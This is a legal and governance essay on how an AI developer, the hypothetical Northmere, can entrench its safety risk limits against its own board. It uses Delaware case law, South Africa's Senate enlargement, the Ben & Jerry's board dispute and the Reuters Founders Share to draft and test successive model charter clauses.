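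The neighbouring clause gave the junior holders a vote before Juniper could merge into another company, with an exception for wholly owned subsidiaries. Such an exception can be dangerous even though an internal merger brings in no outsider, because the company sets the terms for both sides, as it did in the internal mergers at Avatex and Juniper.

Juniper's new charter kept the veto over senior shares almost unchanged, so the merger did not completely remove that obstacle. Noble held that issuing the new shares was a separate act from the merger and required the junior holders' vote. But the charter let CIBC waive that vote on their behalf, so the veto gave them little protection against CIBC. The exception was a waiver that would reduce their "financial or economic rights". Noble found this exception ambiguous, and the ambiguity counted against Benchmark because it had to prove its case.

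The facts also weakened Benchmark's case. Juniper was about to fall below its required level of capital, and the junior holders would have received almost nothing in a liquidation. Noble thought stopping the deal would do more harm than allowing it. Northmere's trustees should expect a similar argument, since a board that wants looser limits may well say the company needs them to survive.

### Greenmont: other stockholders convert the veto away

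Mary's Gone Crackers, a baked goods company, had two series of preferred stock. Its charter required approval from a majority of Series B for twelve kinds of action, including any charter amendment and anything that "alters or changes" the series' rights. The drafters referred to mergers twice, so they had apparently read Avatex. The investment firm Greenmont held 7.4 million of at most 12.4 million Series B shares, so it could block any of these actions by itself.

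Another clause let the holders of 51 per cent of the preferred stock, with both series combined, convert every preferred share into common stock. The Series A holders appear to have owned most of the preferred stock and had fewer special rights to lose. In February 2012 the company approached only holders who had indicated they would agree. On 17 February their consents reached 51 per cent, and every preferred share automatically became a common share. Later that day the company amended its charter to delete the provisions on preferred stock.

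In *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc*, Parsons (2012), another Chancery judge, upheld both steps. The power to convert had always been among the Series B's rights and restrictions, so using it "effectuates an existing right" and does not change one. The veto over charter amendments lasted only while Series B shares were outstanding, and none were left by the time of the amendment.

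Greenmont argued that the conversion and the amendment were a single plan and that the court should judge them together. Parsons judged them separately, as Delaware courts generally do with corporate acts. Both steps took place in one day, and the merger wording did not help Greenmont because there was no merger.

Northmere could create the same problem by accident. It might later sell preferred stock to investors on terms that let most of the preferred stockholders convert "all preferred stock". If the golden share is legally preferred stock, the investors could then convert it into one common share with no veto. The golden share's own terms should therefore prohibit converting or redeeming it without the trust's consent.

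### Other routes and the words that answer them

**Issuing new voting shares.** No number of new common shares can outvote a golden share that votes separately as a class, but Northmere could issue enough to outvote the founder. If the charter lets the board issue enough voting stock, four directors could sell it to an ally, who would then supply the majority for a merger, so the trust cannot rely on a friendly founder. The clause should specify that the golden share votes "separately as a class" and that the company cannot add shares to that class.

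A buyer who acquires 90 per cent of the voting shares can use a short-form merger, which does not need the usual stockholder vote. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Delaware's High Court Distinguishes Between Statutory Right to Vote on Merger* (2008) describes a case in which preferred stockholders had a contractual right to consent to a merger. They argued that their shares should count towards the 90 per cent test, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this because a right to consent is different from a right to vote. Northmere's golden share should therefore carry a right to vote on mergers, and the clause should also name short-form mergers.

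**Reincorporating in another state.** The Trade Desk's charter required two-thirds of the votes to "amend or repeal" certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the Delaware company into a Nevada one, with a new charter that conflicted with some of those articles. The chief executive held about 49 per cent of the votes, so the proposal was almost certain to win a simple majority. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that this was enough, because the two-thirds rule covered only amendments and the move was a conversion under section 266. Tesla's charter had a similar clause, according to *Supermajority Requirement Inapplicable in the Context of a Reincorporation to Nevada*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

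For companies incorporated before August 2022, section 266(k) normally extends any charter restriction on mergers to conversions. A newer company has to name conversions in its charter. The trust could still claim that a move out of Delaware was unfair, since Delaware courts test directors' actions for fairness as well as legal authority. But Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) reports that the court gave Tripadvisor's board the usual deference over its move to Nevada, in a case where nobody had alleged existing or threatened litigation. A move would also end the golden share's protection under section 242(b)(2) of Delaware law.

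**Selling the business.** Northmere's charter binds Northmere but not a buyer of its assets. The Delaware statute on selling a whole business refers to a "sale, lease or exchange" of all or substantially all the assets. Fioravanti discusses a charter that included "other disposition" and "intellectual property", wording the Supreme Court read as broader than the statute. An AI developer needs the broader wording because its main asset may be a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Northmere could license a copy of the weights without selling anything, so the clause should cover licences and the transfer of a single model.

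**Moving models or staff to an affiliate.** An affiliate is a company that controls Northmere, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The closest case concerns the delivery company UPS, which put a new parent company above itself in 1999. UPS stockholders exchanged their shares for shares in the parent, which had a different charter. The old charter required a larger vote to amend or delete one of its provisions, but the Court of Chancery held that this requirement did not apply, because the old charter remained unchanged in what was now a subsidiary.

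Northmere's board could also avoid the risk limits without a new parent company. Four directors could create a subsidiary, copy the weights to it, move the research staff there and release the model from it. If the limits bind only Northmere, they would remain unchanged and the trust would have no change to veto. Forbidding the transfer until the subsidiary has accepted the same limits and given the trust the same veto would close this route.

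### The model clause, second version

The clause now belongs in the charter, in the terms of the trust's golden share. Paragraphs 3 and 4, which define the risk limits and loosening, stay the same except that paragraph 3 now identifies the safety framework by its date. New words elsewhere are in bold.

> 1. A protected change is void unless the Board, the Trust and the Safety Committee have each approved its exact text in writing **before it takes effect. Where the law requires a stockholder vote, the Trust approves by voting its share separately as a class. Nobody else may cast or waive that vote.**
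>
> 2. A protected change is anything that would, in one step or several, **and whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, transfer, dissolution or otherwise**:
>    (a) loosen a risk limit;
>    (b) repeal, amend, suspend, waive or replace any part of this clause;
>    (c) change the meaning of a term used in this clause or in a risk limit; or
>    **(d) convert, redeem, cancel or reassign the Trust's share, or add shares to its class.**
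>
> 5. No other power **in this charter or** the framework, permanent or temporary, covers a protected change. **This includes any power to convert or redeem shares.**
>
> **6. The following are always protected changes, even if the only other party is Northmere's own subsidiary:**
>    **(a) a merger or consolidation of Northmere, including a short-form merger;**
>    **(b) a conversion of Northmere into another kind of company, or a move to another state or country;**
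>    **(c) an exchange of shares that gives Northmere a new parent; and**
>    **(d) a sale, lease, licence or other disposition of substantially all of Northmere's assets or intellectual property.**
>
> **7. Northmere may not give another company, including an affiliate, control of a model covered by the risk limits, or transfer the staff who develop it, until that company has adopted this clause and given the Trust an equivalent vote. Any exception is a protected change.**

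In paragraph 1, "before it takes effect" replaces "beforehand" because the trust has to vote after the board on mergers as well as on charter amendments. The last sentence is there because CIBC could waive Benchmark's vote. The list in paragraph 2 uses the Avatex wording and adds conversions, which that wording did not name. Paragraph 2(d) and the end of paragraph 5 cover the situation Greenmont faced.

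Paragraph 6 goes beyond the Avatex wording by giving the trust a vote on every merger, so the trustees don't have to prove that a particular merger repeals or harms anything. Its opening words remove the exception for subsidiaries. Paragraph 7 mentions control because Northmere may need to store its weights on a cloud provider's servers, which is harmless if the provider cannot decide how to use them.

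Investors will probably resist paragraph 6 because it lets three trustees block a sale that has nothing to do with safety. Northmere could offer them an exemption for a merger in which the surviving Delaware company's charter repeats the clause word for word and the trust receives an identical share. A looser test, such as "substantially similar", would let the board decide what counts as similar. The exemption should not cover a move to another state, where the same words may have a different legal effect.

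### Running the test again

The earlier test was to list the provisions that bear on the policy and check who could change each one. These cases show that the list was too short, because a veto also depends on facts that no provision of the policy mentions, such as which company holds the models and which state's law governs that company. The table adds these facts and assumes that a court reads the first version as narrowly as Noble read Juniper's charter. Both versions are in the charter that gives the trust a golden share. As before, the founder has a 55 per cent stake and the board controls the committee's seats.

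| What the veto depends on | Who can change it under the first version | Who can change it under the second version |
|---|---|---|
| The risk limits themselves | Board and trust (7 people) | Board and trust (7) |
| The charter that governs the business | Board and founder, by a merger (5) | Board, founder and trust (8) |
| The state whose law applies | Board and founder, by a conversion (5) | Board, founder and trust (8) |
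| The owner of the business | Board and founder, by a sale (5) | Board, founder and trust (8) |
| The company that holds the models | Board, by a transfer to a subsidiary (4) | Board and trust (7) |

Under the first version, the easiest route needs only four directors. On this reading, the golden share protected Northmere no better than its original board policy did, because the directors could move the models without changing any document. The second version raises the count to seven. Selling new voting shares to an ally doesn't lower the count, because the ally can replace the founder's vote but not the trust's.

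The clause cannot stop researchers from resigning and building a similar model at a new company, even one the founder funds, though it can stop Northmere from giving them the weights. It also does not give the safety committee a real veto, because the board still controls the committee's seats.

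## Keeping the consenting bodies out of the board's hands

Northmere's second model clause still leaves the board in control of the safety committee's seats, so four directors can get the committee's consent by replacing two of its members.

Dismissal is only the most obvious way to take over a consenting body.

| What the board controls | What four directors could do to the safety committee |
|---|---|
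| Appointment | Fill each vacancy with an ally |
| Removal | Dismiss the members who object |
| Size | Add seats and give them to allies |
| Quorum, the number who must attend for a meeting to count | Let one friendly member hold a valid meeting alone |
| Term limits | Set a limit that the objecting members have already passed |
| Eligibility rules | Demand a qualification they lack or a signature they will refuse to give |
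| Mandate | Take the risk limits off the list of subjects the committee decides |
| Budget | Stop paying for its staff and lawyers until it becomes more helpful |

A board that can add seats to the committee can overcome even a high voting threshold. Suppose all three committee members oppose a change, and approval takes a share *q* of the committee's votes. If the board adds *a* allies, the change passes once *a* ≥ *q*(*a* + 3), which means *a* ≥ 3*q*/(1 − *q*). The board needs six new members to meet a two-thirds threshold and nine to meet a three-quarters threshold, so raising the threshold only makes it appoint more people. A threshold written as a fixed number is weaker still, because if two votes always carry a decision, two new allies are enough.

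### South Africa: enlarging the Senate to reach two-thirds

The South Africa Act 1909, a British statute that served as the country's constitution, preserved the right of some non-white men to vote in the Cape Province. Under section 35, Parliament could disqualify Cape voters because of their race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all their members agreed. Section 152 required the same procedure for any change to section 35 or to section 152 itself, so the right had double entrenchment. In 1936, Parliament followed the procedure to remove African voters from the common roll. After that, section 35 mainly protected voters of mixed descent, whom the government officially called Coloured.

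The National Party, which came to power in 1948, wanted to move these voters to a separate roll that would elect four white members of parliament. It had a majority in each house but not two-thirds of the total. In 1951 the houses sat separately and passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by ordinary majorities. The government argued that Parliament had been free to choose its own procedure since Britain gave up its control in 1931, and the appeal court had accepted a similar argument in 1937.

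Coloured voters sued, and all five judges of the appeal court held the Act invalid in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952). They reasoned, much as in *Trethowan*, that "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together on this subject, so the houses sitting apart had not made a law. South Africa's independence did not change this, they held, because a country can be sovereign even if its legislature has to follow a special procedure.

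The government then tried to replace the court. An Act of 1952 made every member of both houses a judge of a new "High Court of Parliament", which could overturn any judgment that struck down an Act. Opposition members stayed away, and the others reversed *Harris* in August. In November the appeal court struck down this Act as well. It held that the constitution entitled voters to the protection of a real court, and that the new body was only Parliament under another name.

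Joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 failed to produce a two-thirds majority, so in 1955 the government used ordinary legislation to change the membership of the appeal court and the Senate. One Act required eleven judges instead of five to hear any case about the validity of an Act of Parliament, and the government appointed the extra judges. The Senate Act almost doubled the number of senators and gave the majority party in each province all of that province's elected seats, which the parties had previously shared in proportion to their strength.

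| | Before the Senate Act | After the Senate Act |
|---|---|---|
| House of Assembly | 159 | 159 |
| Senate | 48 | 89 |
| Both houses | 207 | 248 |
| Two-thirds of both | 138 | 166 |

The National Party had won 94 seats in the House of Assembly in 1953 and held 77 in the new Senate. The total of 171 was five more than it needed. In 1956 a joint sitting passed, by the required majority, an Act that removed the Coloured voters' protection. The Act also barred the courts from ruling on the validity of Acts of Parliament, except those affecting the equal status of English and Afrikaans.

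In *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (1957), the enlarged court upheld the whole scheme by ten judges to one. Chief Justice Centlivres reasoned that the constitution let Parliament decide by ordinary law how the Senate was composed, so the Senate Act was valid whatever its purpose, and the joint sitting had then followed section 152 exactly. Centlivres had led the court in both *Harris* cases, before it was enlarged, so the extra judges may not have changed the result.

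Schreiner dissented. He accepted that Parliament could reshape the Senate for ordinary purposes. But the government had designed this Senate to supply a two-thirds majority in a joint sitting it was already planning, and he did not think such a body counted as a house of Parliament under section 152. Otherwise, any government with an ordinary majority could create a two-thirds majority. Parliament cut the Senate to 54 seats in 1960, which supports his account of the government's purpose. The majority's difficulty with his view was practical, because a court that follows it has to decide how many new senators are too many and why the government added them.

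The protection covered both the right and the procedure, but it failed because it did not cover the make-up of the houses that had to vote. The New South Wales drafters had avoided this mistake in section 7A.

### Ben & Jerry's: what the 2000 agreement protected

A company can take over a consenting body too, and the closest example involves the ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, a British consumer goods company, bought the brand in 2000 through a subsidiary called Conopco and promised that the brand's own board would keep control of its social mission. That board's position resembles that of Northmere's trust, and Unilever is the party that might want to get rid of it. Co-founder Cohen (2022) gave a court the text of the merger agreement in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*.

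The agreement fixed the board at eleven seats. Seven belonged to independent "Class I" directors, two to nominees of a company called Meadowbrook Lane, one to a Unilever nominee and one to the brand's chief executive. Directors served one-year terms. Each class chose its own candidates, and Conopco had to elect them. Conopco had to remove a director if a majority of that director's class asked in writing. It could "not otherwise remove" any director except the chief executive and the Unilever nominee.

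The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found the action inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

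These terms were stronger than most companies would accept, and the agreement gave them some protection. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointment and removal, and changing a term that an outsider could enforce required that person's signature. But the agreement didn't give directors the right to enforce the social mission. The new articles of incorporation attached to it were also much looser than the agreement. They let the board set its own size and rewrite the bylaws, and the agreement only required the company's documents to be amended later "to the extent necessary".

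### From the Israel dispute to the new eligibility rules

In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, the independent board declined to renew its Israeli licensee's contract despite Unilever's objections. Several US states' pension funds sold their Unilever holdings. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories.

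The directors sued that July, arguing that Unilever had disposed of trademark rights without their consent. Unilever answered that the decision was operational. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that a judge in a separate investor case also found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott. The directors and Unilever settled their suit in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's primary responsibility and to make payments to human rights causes and Palestinian almond farmers.

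In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added complaints that it had blocked criticism of President Trump. Unilever denies censoring the brand. Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which is on the directors' side, alleges in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that in February 2024 the head of Unilever's ice cream business told the brand's chief executive, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to get rid of the directors or fire him. Unilever later replaced the chief executive.

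Unilever spun off its ice cream business on 6 December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Nine days later, the brand announced a nine-year limit on board service, which immediately forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2007 (BNN Bloomberg, *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits*, 2025). Two more directors had to leave by the end of the month, and three others faced removal unless they completed training and met further requirements (DiNapoli, *Ben & Jerry's board says more directors face removal*, 2025). By 23 January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026).

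The directors' side also alleges that Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent director. It says that Magnum's chief executive called the appointment of a new Class I director, Chris Miller, "excellent news", and that Magnum rejected him days later under bylaws it had adopted after his appointment. Magnum maintains that he was never properly appointed.

### Whether an eligibility rule is a removal

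The company presents the changes as ordinary good governance. Ben & Jerry's announcement said the term limit followed best practice and Magnum's own model, and that the changes complied with the merger agreement. In a statement to VermontBiz (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*), Magnum promised a refreshed board with an independent chair and an independent majority. In court, the companies argue that they amended the bylaws lawfully, that the new rules were existing requirements put in writing, and that the directors gave up their right to object by accepting earlier amendments in 2022.

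The directors argue that a rule that forces a sitting member out of office is a removal, whatever the company calls it. No majority of Class I asked for a removal. Ben & Jerry's Foundation adds that the agreement contains no term limit and that the companies' own brief describes the eligibility requirements as new.

The agreement's wording favours the directors on most of these points. It defines an "Ineligible Director" only as someone who was on the board in April 2000 and then obstructed the sale, for example by disparaging it. This looks like a closed list, which Magnum has no obvious power to extend. Magnum's better argument is that directors serve one-year terms, so a term limit applied at the next annual election removes nobody, because each director's term has already ended. But Conopco had promised to elect whomever the class chose, and Mittal lost her seat immediately. Magnum can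 also point out that every director had to agree to follow Unilever's code of conduct, though the agreement did not make breaching the code a ground for removal.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement's plain meaning gave the Class I directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names. This fits how the agreement divided enforcement in 2000. The directors can defend their seats in court, but not the social mission the seats were meant to protect. Magnum, which has replaced Unilever as the main defendant according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*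 (2026), welcomed the ruling.

Five days later the company named three new independent directors. Mirza (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* that their backgrounds include civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added them improperly, while its spokesperson said they gave the brand the governance the merger agreement required. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. The court has yet to decide whether the eligibility rules were lawful.

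Even if the former directors win, the new board will have been acting in the meantime. The three appointments also exposed a weakness in self-appointment. The agreement let "a majority of directors then in office" in each class choose that class's candidates, but it did not specify who would choose them if every director in a class left at once.

### Reuters: a company that exists to hold one share

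The news agency Reuters took a different approach in 1984, when the newspapers that owned it prepared to sell shares to the public. They feared that a single owner might bend the agency's reporting, so they created a separate company, the Reuters Founders Share Company, and gave it one special share. The new company's directors, known as trustees, must uphold principles on Reuters' independence and freedom from bias. The arrangement continued after Reuters merged with the Canadian company Thomson in 2008 to form Thomson Reuters.

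The Founders Share normally has no influence on a stockholder vote. If an outsider acquires 15 per cent or more of the voting shares without the trustees' approval, or tries to take control, the trustees can cast enough votes to defeat that outsider. Nobody may change the rights of the Founders Share without the Founders Share Company's written consent, so a hostile majority cannot vote away the share's powers in order to take over the agency.

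The Thomson Reuters board does not choose the trustees either. A nomination committee proposes them, and its members have included judges of the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of press associations and some of the trustees themselves. The Thomson Reuters board and the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, have also been represented, but with only a minority of the seats. Trustees serve five-year terms and can normally stay for no more than fifteen years, a limit they know about when they join.

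No hostile bidder has publicly forced the trustees to use the share's votes, and no court appears to have ruled on them. The most serious test was the Thomson merger, which gave Woodbridge more than half of the combined company. One of the principles was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The trustees nevertheless approved Woodbridge as an owner, in return for its promise to support the principles. The arrangement worked in that the buyer had to ask for approval and give something in return. But it also shows that even when a veto is secure, its strictness depends on the people who hold it. The share may also have deterred other bidders, but that effect can't be measured.

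### Who should fill the seats

Northmere could copy this structure for its safety committee. The committee is not a legal entity, so it cannot easily own a share. A small company could own one for it, with the three committee members as its only directors and members. If that share forms its own class, Delaware law gives its holder a separate vote on losing its rights, as the trust already has. The remaining weakness is that the board chooses the committee members, and moving that power to the trust would not help.

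| Who can replace committee members at will | Who can loosen the limits | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Four directors and three trustees | 7 |
| The trust | The same four directors and three trustees | 7 |
| One outside official | Four directors, three trustees and the official | 8 |
| Nobody | Four directors, three trustees and two committee members | 9 |

A body adds to the count only if no other consenting body controls its seats. (The same point matters for OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees.)

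Self-appointment keeps the board out, but the members may choose people who think as they do, and they may all leave together, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. An outside appointer brings in new people but may refuse to act or depend on the company for money. Northmere can combine the two by letting the committee fill its own vacancies and naming an outside body, such as a national academy of engineering, to fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days. The outside body should have no power to dismiss anyone. Staggered six-year terms, with one ending every two years, would prevent the whole committee from changing at once.

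### Removal, money and mandate

A rule that nobody can ever remove a member would go too far. Magnum's accusations against Mittal may or may not be true, but under the 2000 agreement only her fellow Class I directors could have removed her for them. If they had refused to act on a well-founded complaint, Magnum would have had no lawful way to remove her. A neutral person should decide such cases. Ben & Jerry's Foundation itself argues that Unilever should have agreed on an independent investigator with the other directors and put the evidence to them.

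Northmere's clause can go further by giving the decision to an arbitrator whom neither side employs. It should list the grounds, such as serious misconduct, lasting incapacity or an undisclosed financial interest, and exclude disagreement with the board. A vague ground such as "conduct harmful to the company" would let the board present almost any refusal as misconduct.

A budget needs a formula, and the 2000 agreement had a good one for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that depends on the brand for its money. The payment started at $1.1 million a year and rose with prices and sales. But after ten years the company could stop paying if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever, and from the start the foundation could lose its money if a trustee disparaged the company. Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding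 restored* that the foundation says its operations are at risk because the company has cut its funding, while Magnum says it is firmly committed to paying. Northmere should pay its committee's budget in advance and not make it depend on whether the board likes the committee's work.

The committee's mandate needs the same protection as its seats, because a committee with secure seats can't check the board if it has nothing to decide. The second version of the clause already stops the board from changing the definition of "risk limit" on its own, but the board could still withhold test results from the committee and then demand a quick vote.

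### The model clause, third version

These additions go into the charter with the rest of the clause. The existing paragraphs protecting the trust's share and vote now protect the committee's share in the same way. Paragraph 2 now covers one more kind of protected change, and three paragraphs are new.

> 2. **(e) change the appointment, removal, number, terms, eligibility, quorum, voting rules, powers or budget of the Trust or the Safety Committee.**
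>
> **8. The Safety Committee has three seats, and its members fill any vacancy. If a seat is empty for 60 days, the Outside Appointer named in this charter fills it. The Committee approves a change only if the holders of at least two of the three seats vote for it. An empty seat counts as a vote against.**
>
> **9. Only an arbitrator independent of Northmere may remove a member during a term, and only for serious misconduct, lasting incapacity or an undisclosed financial interest. Disagreement with the Board is not misconduct. No new term limit or eligibility rule applies to a member already in office.**
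>
> **10. Northmere must pay the Committee's budget for each year in advance, adjusted for inflation, and must give the Committee all relevant test results at least 30 days before it votes.**

Under paragraph 2(e), the board may enlarge the committee only with the consent of the committee and the trust. The South African constitution lacked such a provision. The last sentence of paragraph 9 addresses the kind of retroactive term limit used at Ben & Jerry's and avoids the argument about whether an eligibility rule counts as a removal.

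Paragraph 8 measures votes as a share of all seats, not of the members who attend, so the board gains nothing from a vacancy or a meeting called at short notice. However, two empty seats block every protected change until somebody fills them, which is why the Outside Appointer has a deadline.

A charter can bind Northmere, but it cannot change the trust agreement or the articles of the committee's company. Both documents therefore need a matching rule that nobody may change how trustees or committee members gain or lose their seats without all three consents. Otherwise, three trustees could agree to let the board appoint future trustees, which would give the board control of the trust's veto.

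With those rules in place, and assuming a court enforces them, loosening the limits lawfully requires at least four directors, three trustees and two committee members. Northmere's framework appeared to require the same total of nine people before, but four directors could then delete the consent rule by themselves.

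## Enforcing the rule and leaving a lawful way to change it

The count of nine holds only if the directors follow the clause or a court makes them. Four directors could ignore the clause, loosen a limit by resolution and release a model the next day. They would succeed if the trustees found out too late, had no right to sue, or won a judgment that no longer changed anything.

### Finding out in time

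Suppose the directors vote on 1 March and Northmere releases the model on 2 March. If California's publication duty applies, the company has until 31 March to publish the new text, so the trustees may first read about the change four weeks after the release. A judge could still order Northmere to switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but no order can recall copies of the weights once Northmere has published them.

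The third version of the clause gives the committee test results 30 days before it votes, but directors who skip the vote never trigger that duty. A right to request information would help a little. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes one that they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. But trustees have to suspect something before they know what to ask for. Northmere should therefore have to send both bodies every proposed change to the framework before it takes effect, including changes the board considers routine.

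### Who can go to court

The trust is in the best position to sue. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so the owner of the golden share can sue over its own vote, and so can the small company that holds the committee's share. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement let the company sue to enforce the board's powers, including those over the social mission, but in August 2026 a judge found that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. Northmere's clause should let each body enforce every paragraph by itself, both because of that ruling and because trustees who like a change will not sue over the committee's missing consent.

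Other stockholders are less useful for enforcement. Suppose Northmere is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter lets stockholders sue to enforce that balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 per cent or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. If Northmere were worth $50 billion, its stockholders would need $1 billion of stock to sue before a listing and $2 million after it.

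Even stockholders who met the 2 per cent threshold would probably lose. Section 365 protects a balancing decision by informed, disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The section also gives the intended beneficiaries no claim of their own. A claim that the board skipped a required vote is much easier to prove. Because that claim does not concern how well the directors balanced interests, the threshold should not stop the trust from bringing it with a single share.

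State attorneys general supervise charities, so one could help enforce the rule if a charity held the veto. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) doubt that this enforcement is dependable, because an attorney general may lack the will, the means or the political clout to act. Northmere could make its trust a charity to add this enforcer, but the trustees should not expect a public official to act within days.

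A party to a contract can sue to enforce it, and the parties can agree in advance what a judge should do. The Ben & Jerry's merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that the company would be entitled to an injunction, a court order to stop or undo something. This wording answers the objection that money is an adequate remedy, although a judge may still weigh the harm to each side. The party also has to sue early. When the Ben & Jerry's board sued in the company's name in 2022, Unilever had already disposed of the Israeli rights.

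Someone also needs to be able to sue the trustees. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough. The company and its stockholders have reason to sue trustees who obstruct the business, but less reason to sue trustees who approve everything. Northmere's trust agreement could give the same right to the Outside Appointer, which has no money at stake.

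### Void and voidable acts

A void act never has legal effect. Nobody can ratify it (approve it afterwards), and the company cannot defend it by arguing that the challenge came late. A voidable act stands until a court sets it aside. The company can often ratify it, and can defend it by arguing that the challenger waited too long or went along with it.

The Delaware Supreme Court greatly narrowed the first category in January 2026, when it reversed Laster's decision in Moelis. Laster (2026) explains the new test in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*. An act is voidable if the company could have reached the same result by any lawful means, including means it did not use. The challenger must explain why no such means existed. The Supreme Court drew the test from a 2005 case about a meeting called on two days' notice when the bylaws required ten. The company could have given proper notice,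 so the decisions taken at the meeting were only voidable.

If Northmere's board loosened a limit without the trust's consent, the trustees and the directors could each find support in this law. The trustees would cite the Supreme Court's statement that acts a charter specifically prohibits are void, and would add that the 2005 case involved a bylaw, which ranks below a charter. The directors would reply that Northmere could have loosened the limit lawfully by getting the three consents, just as the other company could have given ten days' notice. The directors' argument fits the new test better, so the trustees should plan on the change being voidable.

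They cannot safely rely on the word "void" in the clause to excuse a delay. Delaware courts used to give great weight to contracts that declared a breach void, but Laster notes that the legislature has since abolished that kind of incurable voidness. The word is still evidence that the parties did not want the change to stand.

Laches is a defence based on the claimant's delay in suing. In Moelis, according to HSF Kramer (2026), the court borrowed a three-year limit from the statute that governs similar claims. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the stockholder argued the agreement was a continuing wrong that gave him a new claim every day it remained in force. The court disagreed because the company had signed the agreement at a single point in time, and its later effects did not restart the limit.

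Northmere's trustees would therefore have trouble suing in 2031 if they had discovered a loosened limit in 2027 and complained privately for four years. In practice they have much less than three years to sue, because a court order is most useful before the release.

Laches can also protect a consent rule. Suppose that five years after Northmere adopts the trust's veto, a stockholder notices a legal defect that makes it voidable. The company can raise the same defence that Moelis did. Cooley expects the ruling to make such challenges harder to bring in practice. A consent rule that has been in place for three years is therefore safer than a new one, if the company wants to defend it.

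### A right to notice is not a right to consent

A body with a right to consent can stop a change by doing nothing, while one with only a right to notice has to find some other power to stop it. Fried and Reiter point out this difference between the two AI companies they study. OpenAI's foundation can veto certain major transactions, whereas Anthropic's trust is entitled only to five days' notice of such transactions.

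Some rights fall in between. At Goosehead Insurance, an agreement required the founders and other early owners to approve mergers, new lines of business and many other actions. A stockholder sued after the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer and the share price fell by more than a fifth in a day. Under the settlement that Laster approved in June 2026, the board may act without the owners' approval if it reasonably determines that its legal duties require it to. It must normally give the owners notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its reasoning in court.

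| What the trust and committee have | What the board must do before loosening a limit | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Inform them | 4 |
| Consultation | Ask for their views and consider them | 4 |
| Consent, with an exception like Goosehead's | Get their consent, or hold a hearing and be ready to defend the exception in court | 4 |
| Consent | Get their consent | 9 |

Directors who want to release a profitable model will often believe that their duties require it, so an exception like Goosehead's would leave Northmere's trustees arguing after the decision about whether that belief was reasonable. Notice is still useful alongside a veto because it gives the trustees time to go to court.

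### The case against strong entrenchment

A rule that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct. Suppose each of Northmere's three bodies decides independently and approves 90 per cent of good changes to a risk limit and 20 per cent of reckless ones.

| | Good corrections that pass | Reckless changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 90% | 20% |
| All three bodies | 73% | 0.8% |

The two extra vetoes stop nearly all reckless changes, but they also raise the share of good corrections that fail from 10 to 27 per cent. This is a good trade if a reckless change could be catastrophic and a failed correction only costs money. It is a worse trade if the old limit is dangerous, for example because it requires a test that no longer detects anything.

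Entrenchment also lets the directors who adopt a limit bind later directors, who will know more. The later directors can still ask the other bodies for consent, but they start at a disadvantage that the first directors did not have.

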